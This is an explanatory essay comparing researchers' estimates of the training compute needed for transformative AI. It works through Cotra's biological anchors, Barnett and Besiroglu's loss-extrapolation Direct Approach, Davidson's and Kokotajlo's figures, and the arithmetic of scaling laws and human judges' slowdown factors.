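# Comparing estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI

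## What a compute requirement is and how it is estimated

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since 2020, several researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. They chose computation partly because it is easy to measure, while data and algorithms have no standard unit, and partly because they thought it was the most likely bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough computing power to make them competitive.

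The central estimates run from about 3 × 10^29 to about 10^36 arithmetic operations, so the highest is roughly three million times the lowest. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but some arises because the forecasters assumed algorithms from different years, estimated the requirement for slightly different targets, or published different kinds of numbers.

### Operations, parameters, tokens and loss

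The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the rate of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). These are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for either. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. Running continuously for a year, one A100 would perform about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

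Forecasters usually compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are factors of ten. A total of 10^35 is three OOMs larger than 10^32, a factor of a thousand. The difference between 10^35 and 3 × 10^35 is about half an OOM, which matters little when the estimates are this uncertain.

A language model is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

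The cost of this follows from a simple count. In a basic neural network, as Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, notes, each parameter accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition every time the model runs. That makes two FLOP per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

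C ≈ 6 × N × D

Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (5.4 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11), or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the total Epoch AI reports. A single A100 running at the rate above would need about 800 years to perform that much computation. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP is about forty billion times the computation used to train PaLM. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, N should count only the parameters in use.

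Training pushes down a quantity called loss, the average penalty for having given a low probability to the token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula that captures the pattern is a scaling law. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

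L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as parameters and data increase, and together they make up the reducible loss. Since C is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can use more parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for the budget is called compute-optimal.

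AI companies still follow loss closely. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, expressed as perplexity, an equivalent measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from those 13 models that log-perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn by trial and feedback to solve science problems or write code. The 6ND rule also leaves out reinforcement learning if D counts only pretraining tokens, so a full estimate for a recent model has to add that computation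 separately.

### The baseline year

A compute requirement is the amount of training FLOP that would suffice for TAI, given the algorithms of a stated year. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson counts an amount as sufficient if experts in 2020 could have trained the system with it, given two to five years to experiment with that compute and design a training run. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett defines the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI arrives, assuming that nobody acts to delay it. Neither definition includes the further compute needed to run millions of copies of the finished model.

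The stated year is the baseline year, and a requirement without one has no meaning. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a system that would have taken 10^35 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020 should take less with those of 2023. To keep track of this, forecasters use effective compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the baseline year

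In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software is equivalent to ten used with 2020 software. A developer in 2025 could then meet a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, stated in terms of 2020 algorithms, with a training run of 10^34 physical FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the actual rate of software improvement, and its figures are somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

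Effective compute treats better algorithms as a single multiplier that is the same for small and enormous training runs. This simplification may be a poor one across many orders of magnitude. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives the Transformer as a counterexample. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM design in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows with model size. The gain that researchers measure at 10^20 FLOP may therefore differ from the gain at 10^30 FLOP.

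Davidson's framework also makes the more basic assumption that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train transformative AI in 2020, and he lists this among its limitations. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, thinks the assumption is obviously true, since a blind search over possible networks would eventually find the right one. He sees the open question as whether a "large but not too large" amount would be enough.

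To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster must also project chip prices, spending and the pace of algorithmic progress. Errors in those projections change the date but not the requirement. Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as Cotra's framework but got a median year of 2043 rather than her 2053, mainly because he allowed for more spending and for AI speeding up its own development. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later review by John Crox, who found that both had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Correcting that error makes their dates earlier without changing their requirements.

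### Medians and upper bounds

Forecasters usually express a compute requirement as a probability distribution and quote its median, the amount with half the probability on either side. They seldom give just one number because the estimate is a product of inputs that are each uncertain by several orders of magnitude. In the part of Cotra's report that scales up a neural network to match the brain, the median ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on a single input, the effective horizon length (how much experience a model must process to learn whether a change in its behaviour helped).

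Kokotajlo reads a median of 10^35 FLOP as answering "50%" to the question of whether 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough. It doesn't mean that 10^35 is the most likely value or that smaller runs would fail. Barnett centres his own distribution on about 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three OOMs. If it is bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, he gives roughly a one-in-six chance that less than 10^29 would be enough, and about the same chance that even 10^35 would not be. Two forecasters whose medians are three OOMs apart may still have distributions that mostly overlap.

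The average would be much less useful than the median here. Suppose a forecaster thinks 10^30, 10^35 and 10^40 equally likely. The median is 10^35, but the average is about 3 × 10^39, because it depends almost entirely on the largest value.

Barnett and Besiroglu instead estimate an upper bound, the compute that would be enough to train a model whose writing an expert could hardly tell from a person's. They assume that a model that passes this test must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. But a model can be competent without imitating people, just as a program can be very good at Go while playing in a way no one would mistake for human. Competence may therefore take less compute than they estimate. They call the bound soft because it depends on guesses about how well human judges can tell the two kinds of writing apart and on a scaling law holding far beyond the data it is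 based on.

Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model turns the ceiling into a central estimate by shifting the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run of 2023. It multiplies each value's distance from 10^25, measured in OOMs, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. The fraction is a judgement about how much less computation the other routes to TAI might need, and in this example it lowers the estimate by about three OOMs. Comparing one method's ceiling with another's median without such a correction gives a false impression of agreement or disagreement.

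Cotra's median is partly an upper bound, because it estimates the computation needed for only one route to TAI, training a single very large model. Epoch AI remarks that this route is unusually brute-force. If another route needs less computation, the requirement for TAI by any route is lower than her estimate.

### Four ways of estimating

The oldest of the four methods is based on biology. Cotra uses quantities such as the brain's computation over a lifetime, or over all of evolution, to estimate the computation needed to train a comparable model. Her combined median estimate is about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

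Barnett and Besiroglu extrapolate a scaling law to estimate the compute at which a model's text would pass for human writing over the length of a scientific paper. Barnett treats the result, about 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, as a soft upper bound. His own central estimate is about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

Davidson estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do different shares of the economy's cognitive tasks. He guesses that AI able to do all of them would take about 10,000 times as much as AI able to do a fifth. His central estimate for all of them is about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

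Kokotajlo fixes the compute at 10^35 FLOP and the algorithms at those of 2020, then asks what people could build. He gives a 90% chance that the result would include something transformative. His later median estimate of the compute required was about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

These methods have slightly different targets. Cotra's is a single "transformative model", many copies of which would together have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's definition is similar, but any mixture of systems could satisfy it. Barnett defines TAI by its effects, such as world output rising 30% above its previous yearly peak. But the calculation behind his compute figure concerns human-like scientific text, and connecting that to TAI takes a further argument.

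Davidson's target is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and he includes the thinking part of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. This looks like the most demanding of the four targets. Davidson says that AI that could do half of these tasks might already have a nearly transformative effect. On his scale, four OOMs separate a fifth of the tasks from all of them, and half falls somewhere in that range. Some of the difference between his 10^36 and the lower estimates could therefore come from the target alone. It is hard to say how much, because the targets don't always determine the estimates. In its summary of Cotra's report, Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same biological quantities under a somewhat different definition of TAI.

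To compare the estimates fairly, we first need to know what each one assumes, what it estimates, and whether its main figure is a median, a ceiling or a probability. We can then adjust the figures so that they all assume the algorithms of a single year. Next, we can compare the estimates' other assumptions, especially model size, training data and the length of task a model must handle, and work out how much of the remaining gap each one accounts for. Finally, we can test the forecasts against the models that companies have trained since.

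## Reading a brain-based estimate

Cotra's median of about 10^35 FLOP combines six estimates, which she calls biological anchors. For four of them, she starts from how fast the human brain computes and uses results from machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of similar power. For the other two, she starts from the total computation of a human lifetime or of evolution.

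### From the brain to a model

The first input is the brain's computing power, which Cotra puts at about 10^15 FLOP/s. She relies on a 2020 review by Joseph Carlsmith, then her colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods is to count the signals passed between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence one another, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. That makes between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain would take between 10^13 and about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, though he didn't rule out much higher figures.

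Cotra then multiplies by ten, which gives 10^16 FLOP/s for a transformative model. The factor of ten allows for the quality of 2020 designs, since the computing power a model needs depends on how well people can design models. She draws partly on a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to be ten to a thousand times worse than their natural counterparts in energy consumption. On the other hand, a transformative model wouldn't need many of the abilities that helped our ancestors survive. Cotra also compares existing models with animals. Her framework implies that the models of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she sees nothing obviously wrong with that. These comparisons don't establish a precise factor, and she allows about three OOMs of uncertainty on either side.

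She states the figure per subjective second because a model can run faster or slower than a person. People read three or four words per second, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. Epoch AI quotes her example of a model that performs a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads a thousand times as fast. That model does about as much computation per subjective second as a person's brain.

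The next step is to estimate how many parameters such a model would have. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP every time the model runs. Cotra expects a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second, a range that covers the rates at which synapses fire and people speak, read and react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP/s would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than her figure for the brain's synapses. Her estimate is towards the low end of the range because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data and developers would try to keep the number down.

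Little of the rest of this calculation is biological. Epoch AI says the anchors built on it don't really correspond to any biological process, and suggests reading them as estimates of the computation needed to train a model as good as the human brain.

### From a model to a training run

Like the 6ND rule, Cotra's formula for training compute multiplies the cost of processing each piece of experience by the amount of experience the model needs:

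training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, 10^16 in the central case. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed for training, where each data point is one horizon. Cotra estimates from earlier training runs that K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about six times as many data points.

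She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. For a model that handles customer service calls, H could be seconds, because much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English, and a model gets feedback on that with almost every word. For a model that can learn new skills as efficiently as a person, H could be months or years, because evolution probably shaped that ability in our ancestors, with feedback about once per generation.

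Cotra treats horizon lengths from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years) as plausible, and divides this range into three bands of three orders of magnitude each, with each band serving as a separate anchor. Short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, medium horizons up to about 12 days, and long horizons up to about 32 years. The bands' midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 seconds, about 9 hours and 1 year.

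In the medium-horizon anchor, for example, H is about 32,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours. Raising 3 × 10^14 to the power 0.8 gives about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying that by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14, the number of nine-hour stretches of experience the model would need. Together they last about 2 × 10^19 subjective seconds, or more than 600 billion years, so developers would have to run many copies at once and much faster than real time. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training would take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

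Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. The same arithmetic gives twice her median for long horizons and twenty times her median for short horizons. K seems to explain part of the difference. In a discussion under *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, the maker of a replica of her model says it used a rule under which a model with 10^12 parameters needs about 10^11.2 data points. With K at 1,700, the same model would need about forty times as many.

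| Anchor | Midpoint of H | Formula with K = 1,700 | Formula with the replica's data rule | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 5 × 10^30 | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 9 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 5 × 10^36 | 10^38 |

The replica's rule comes close for short horizons but falls well below Cotra's median for long ones, so K alone can't explain the difference. No single set of central values could reproduce all three of her medians, because H rises by a factor of 1,000 from one band to the next while her medians rise by a factor of about 3,000. She rounds the medians, and she gets them by combining wide probability distributions, which needn't give the same answer as multiplying the middle values. For rough work, *Biological Anchors*, an essay about her report, gives a simpler rule of H × 10^30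 FLOP, which is within about half an OOM of all three medians.

A larger model increases training compute in two ways, because it does more computation per subjective second and needs more data. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the training compute by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. Cotra's tenfold adjustment from brain to model therefore adds nearly two OOMs to all three of these anchors, although the evidence for it is a loose comparison with other technologies and some impressions of how intelligent bees are.

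Later work bears on both α and H. The experiments in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which led to a revised data rule, support an α of 1. That would raise the requirement, though nostalgebraist (2022) points out that Cotra's range for α included this value. For H, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes reinforcement learning experiments in which compute still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent. The experience needed had a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. If that holds for much larger models, multiplying by H exaggerates the difference between two short horizons, where the fixed part dominates, but is a fair approximation for long ones.

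### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra supposes that training a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. She assumes a person takes a billion seconds to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system.

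She then raises the figure a thousandfold, to 10^27, and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. One reason is that models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar had the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physics that a model would have to acquire. Finally, Cotra thinks a lifetime's computation is more like the energy needed to manufacture something than the energy needed to run it. In Christiano's comparison, human technology trailed nature by more in manufacturing, where the gap was three to five OOMs.

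For the genome anchor, she keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller set than all possible large brains. She uses a horizon of 1 to 32 years, in line with the length of a generation, and gets a median of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

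Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a compact network. Each parameter would have to account for more than ten million operations per second, compared with at most a thousand in the networks she expects. She finds a looser reading more plausible, in which the network is its usual size and the genome only indicates how much of the training must involve long horizons.

She also tries the idea on a smaller problem, training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. For an ordinary network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, her formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. (This result follows from the 3 × 10^9 parameters she assumes in the text, but the printed calculation uses 10^11, which would give a figure nearly twenty times higher.) If the cost depended on the size of a mouse's genome instead,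 it would be a few million dollars. Several groups had tried and failed to get models to learn this way by 2020, and she thinks one of them should have succeeded if it cost only a few million dollars.

The evolution anchor multiplies the time since animals first had neurons by the computation all their nervous systems performed per second. The first neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the rate, Cotra assumes that our average ancestor over that period had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. She supposes that 10^21 of these creatures were alive at a time and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that adds up to 10^41 FLOP.

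Using nematodes is more reasonable than it sounds. Seven billion human brains would together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes, and humans were absent for almost all of the period.

Cotra thinks researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness. But she leaves the median at 10^41, partly because her count may miss some of evolution's computation. Simulating an early ancestor's DNA might take more computation than simulating its few neurons.

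Her estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises this objection. According to a reply, using another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment would leave the total almost unchanged. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is roughly 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. This is about the power of a games console from the early 2000s, enough for a simple game world but far too little for detailed physics. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how rich an environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it. The reply suggests that fairly simple games, played for an extremely long time, could plausibly be enough.

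*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) estimates evolution's computation from energy, without counting animals. Its upper bounds are 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, so by its method Cotra's central figure is at least somewhat too high. Neither dispute has much effect on her overall median, because she gives the evolution anchor little weight and it would still be far above that median if the true figure were a hundred times higher or lower.

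### Ruling out what companies could already afford

Some of these distributions put a fair amount of probability on amounts of computation that companies could easily have paid for by 2020. Cotra thinks this should count against them. AlphaStar's training run took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, and AI companies could have spent far more. If training a transformative model were that cheap, someone would probably have done it already, or at least trained models with a massive effect on the economy.

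She therefore cuts off the bottom of each distribution. She sets the probability to zero below 10^23 FLOP and makes no correction above 10^27 FLOP. Between the two, the correction fades out evenly on the logarithmic scale, so a total of 10^25 FLOP keeps half its original probability. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

The lifetime anchor loses about 30% of its probability this way, and its median rises from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon anchor loses about 10%, and the others lose less than 5%. Cotra also counts the loss against an anchor when she weights it, because the lost probability was on amounts of computation she considers too low.

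The update depends on companies knowing, or being able to guess, what a larger training run would achieve. Cotra calls the procedure a loose approximation and says she doesn't think markets are always efficient or that technology always progresses smoothly. The update matters most for the lifetime anchor, which already had little weight.

### Combining the anchors

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor's distribution is roughly right for the minimum compute needed to train transformative AI. The last row covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

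| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like model, H of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like model, H of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like model, H of weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
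| Evolution | Computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

These figures come from Part 3 of the report. Other summaries give different figures. Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and a median of 10^32, and the long horizon a weight of 20% and a median of 10^37. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the evolution anchor at 10^45.

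Cotra sets some of the weights directly and gets others by subtraction. She first estimates a 90% chance that the computation of the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Her main reason is that machine learning has matched some products of evolution, such as recognising objects, with a minute fraction of the computation. AlphaStar's whole training run used about as much computation as evolution would in a hundredth of a second at 10^25 FLOP/s.

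Next she gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor, or one that requires less computation, would be enough. She regards long horizons as a cautious default because the anchor assumes an ordinary network, ordinary data requirements and no shortcut for learning skills that take months to judge. She divides the 80% into a combined 35% for the three anchors that require the least computation, 30% for medium horizons, which she finds most likely, and 15% for long horizons. She gives evolution another 10%.

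The median of the whole mixture can be estimated from the table. The three anchors below the medium horizon have a combined weight of 35%, and the long horizon, evolution and "none of these" also add up to 35%. The median therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, at around 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Allowing for the spread of each anchor raises it slightly. If every anchor is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the median is close to 10^35 FLOP with a standard deviation of three OOMs and about 1.6 × 10^35 with four.

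So one anchor largely determines the headline figure, even though it has less than a third of the weight. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that dropping every other anchor would barely change the model's results. The other anchors still affect the spread. The anchors' medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and the whole mixture, including the tails, covers some 20 OOMs. On the four-OOM approximation, Cotra's distribution gives about a 10% chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough, and about a 20% chance that 10^41 would not be.

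The median is less robust than the balance between the two sides suggests. Cotra says she can see how someone might give the long-horizon anchor or anything requiring less computation only a one-in-three chance, rather than her 80%. That would put most of the probability on the evolution anchor or beyond, and the median would rise above 10^38. Mistakes in the inputs the anchors share can also move the median, because they shift several anchors in the same direction. For example, without the tenfold adjustment from brain to model, the combined median would fall by about one and a half orders of magnitude.

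Cotra has moved towards the lower figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that by 2022 she had brought her median date for TAI forward to 2040. Some of her reasons concerned the computation required. She was using a somewhat lower bar for TAI, and she thought models might not need special training in how to learn, which made short horizons more plausible. On the same four-OOM approximation, moving all of the long horizon's 15% to the short horizon would lower the median to about 7 × 10^33 FLOP.

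## Reading an estimate extrapolated from training loss

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a testable method that didn't rely on biology. They point out that biological anchors forecast only human-level AI, so nobody can check the forecasts against earlier milestones. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, works out how low a language model's loss must fall before an expert could hardly tell the model's writing from a person's. It then uses a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss.

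### From loss to telling texts apart

A model's loss has two parts. The first is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for someone who knew exactly how often people write each possible continuation. The second is the divergence between the model and the text, the extra loss that comes from getting those probabilities wrong. With p for human text and q for the model,

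loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H is the entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Both are in nats per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Barnett and Besiroglu take the scaling law's irreducible loss, E, as the entropy and its reducible loss, A/N^α + B/D^β, as the divergence.

The divergence also determines how quickly a reader can tell the two kinds of text apart. Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds on whether a person or the model wrote a text. If a person would write the next token 3% of the time and the model 2% of the time, the odds in favour of a person rise by a factor of 1.5. Tokens that the model is more likely to write lower those odds. On average, each token moves the logarithm of the odds towards the right answer by the divergence.

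Suppose the judge stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction. The log-odds have then moved by ln 9, or about 2.2. One verdict in ten is wrong, and in those cases the movement was in the wrong direction, so the average net movement is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. That gives

tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / divergence

At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, for example, an ideal judge would need about 176 tokens, or roughly 130 words.

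A model's k-performance is the average number of tokens a particular judge needs to tell its output from a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with a chess program, counting moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell the program's play from another grandmaster's, the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster or better, because the vast majority of games end before then.

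Human judges need more text than an ideal one, because they don't know the exact probabilities and miss most of the small clues. The slowdown factor is how many times more text they need. Including it gives

k-performance ≈ 1.76 × slowdown factor / divergence

### The default case

To use the formula, a forecaster has to choose a k-performance that would make a model transformative. Epoch AI based its choice on the length of a scientific paper, because it thinks automating science is the most likely way for software alone to transform the world. Its interactive model gives k-performance an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so its median is about 21,000 tokens. Epoch AI puts a typical paper at 5,600 tokens, so the median is nearly four papers long. The slowdown factor has a median of 53. Both distributions come from polls of Epoch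 AI's staff.

These medians and the published formulas are enough to work out a central case by hand. The divergence would have to be

1.76 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats per token

The next step is to find the cheapest training run that gets the reducible loss down to 0.0044. For any compute budget, the lowest loss comes when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues' fit has A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, the limited number of parameters accounts for about 0.0020 of the remaining divergence and the limited data for about 0.0024. Solving for each gives

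N = (406.4 / 0.0020)^(1/0.34) ≈ 4 × 10^15 parameters

D = (410.7 / 0.0024)^(1/0.28) ≈ 5 × 10^18 tokens

C = 6 × N × D ≈ 10^35 FLOP

This model would have about 7,500 times as many parameters as PaLM and would train on about six million times as many tokens.

Epoch AI's page lists A as 306, which looks like a typo. An explainer from Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, gives the original value as 406. Using 306 would lower the requirement by less than half an order of magnitude, to about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

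GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The same fit predicts a loss of about 1.83 nats per token for a run of that size and about 1.69 for the run of 10^35 FLOP. Nearly ten orders of magnitude more compute would therefore reduce the loss by only 7 or 8%. But the reducible part of the loss would fall from 0.14 to 0.0044, so a judge would need about thirty times as much text.

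The fit implies that halving the divergence takes about 90 times as much compute, so even modest uncertainty about the inputs makes the estimate extremely uncertain. If the scaling law is exactly right and only k-performance and the slowdown factor vary, the staff's guesses give a distribution with a standard deviation of about seven OOMs and about a 7% chance that 10^25 FLOP would be enough. When Convergence Analysis ran the authors' notebook, which seems to use slightly different settings, the median was about 10^36 FLOP, or 10^34 with a corrected version of the Hoffmann fit.

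### How slow are human judges?

Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor "perhaps the most subjective" of the inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The experimenters would reward them for speed and for being right about as often as they claimed. The slowdown is the number of words they needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the test with different kinds of text would show whether the factor is constant, as the formula assumes.

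*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses human judgements to estimate the slowdown. The judgements come from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They guessed correctly 60 to 70% of the time, after about 30 to 50 tokens from each side. Liu converts this into 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge of GPT-4 should get about 0.14 nats per token, so the slowdown would be between 5 and 14.

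That is well below the staff's median of 53, and the difference matters a lot. In the table, k-performance stays at 21,000 tokens and only the slowdown changes.

| Slowdown factor | Where it comes from | Divergence needed (nats per token) | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low end of Liu's estimate | 0.0004 | 5 × 10^41 |
| 14 | High end of Liu's estimate | 0.0012 | 7 × 10^38 |
| 53 | Median of the staff poll | 0.0044 | 10^35 |
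| 290 | 85th percentile of the staff poll | 0.024 | 2 × 10^30 |

Better judges make the requirement larger, because the model has to be a closer match to fool them.

Liu's figure challenges the default less than it appears to. Liu treats a judge who is right 70% of the time as having moved to odds of 7 to 3 in the right direction, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu's formula also subtracts the movement of the judges who were wrong. Applying that correction to the same game gives a slowdown between about 12 and 86, a range that includes 53. The game was also a poor test of the slowdown because several bots took part, only GPT-4 had a usable compute estimate, and the players could ask questions, whereas the judge in the formula only reads.

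Liu points out a difficulty with even a careful version of the proposed experiment. Calculating what an ideal judge would conclude from a text requires knowing the probability that a person would have written it, and nobody knows that for a phrase that has never appeared before. Liu suggests comparing two language models instead, perhaps the same model at two randomness settings, because both probabilities are then available. But how well people tell two models apart may differ from how well they tell a model from a person.

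Barnett narrowed the range informally by considering Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their scaling law. By the formula, Chinchilla should fool a judge with a slowdown of 10 for about 70 tokens, and one with a slowdown of 50 for about 360. Someone who thinks it can write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post should therefore put the slowdown somewhere between 10 and 50. For a typical paper of 5,600 tokens, that implies between about 3 × 10^31 and 10^36 FLOP. Barnett said that reasoning of this kind had convinced him to put his central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and to treat 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. This reasoning relies on an impression of whether text is coherent, which is a lower standard than whether it would fool an expert about who wrote it.

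A single factor also may not describe human judges at all. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, notes that judges could learn how slow they are and correct for it. By the time a judge with a slowdown of 53 feels 90% sure, an ideal judge reading the same text would have odds of 9^53 to 1. The slow judge would almost never be wrong and would soon learn to decide earlier. The report's other version, in which people notice only a fraction of the clues, avoids this problem because people can't use the clues they miss. Sempere suspects that people also misread some clues as evidence for the wrong side.

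### Does indistinguishable text imply competence?

The argument for treating a model that passes this test as competent is that any incompetence would show up in its work and let a good enough judge identify the model.

Barnett says his threshold depends on how well people can tell long texts apart and has almost nothing to do with how well they predict tokens. A common objection confuses the two abilities. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even small models such as GPT-2-large. The objection is that if models have already passed people at prediction without being able to do research, a low loss may have little to do with human-level reasoning. But a model that predicts tokens better than people do can still produce text that they recognize as machine-written within a paragraph.

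A harder objection to answer is that a scientific paper takes months of work, most of which does not appear in the text. One commenter compared a paper to an equation, which may be only a few symbols long but take a lot of thought to find. Barnett originally reasoned that anything that produces good, non-fraudulent papers must be able to do the essential steps of research.

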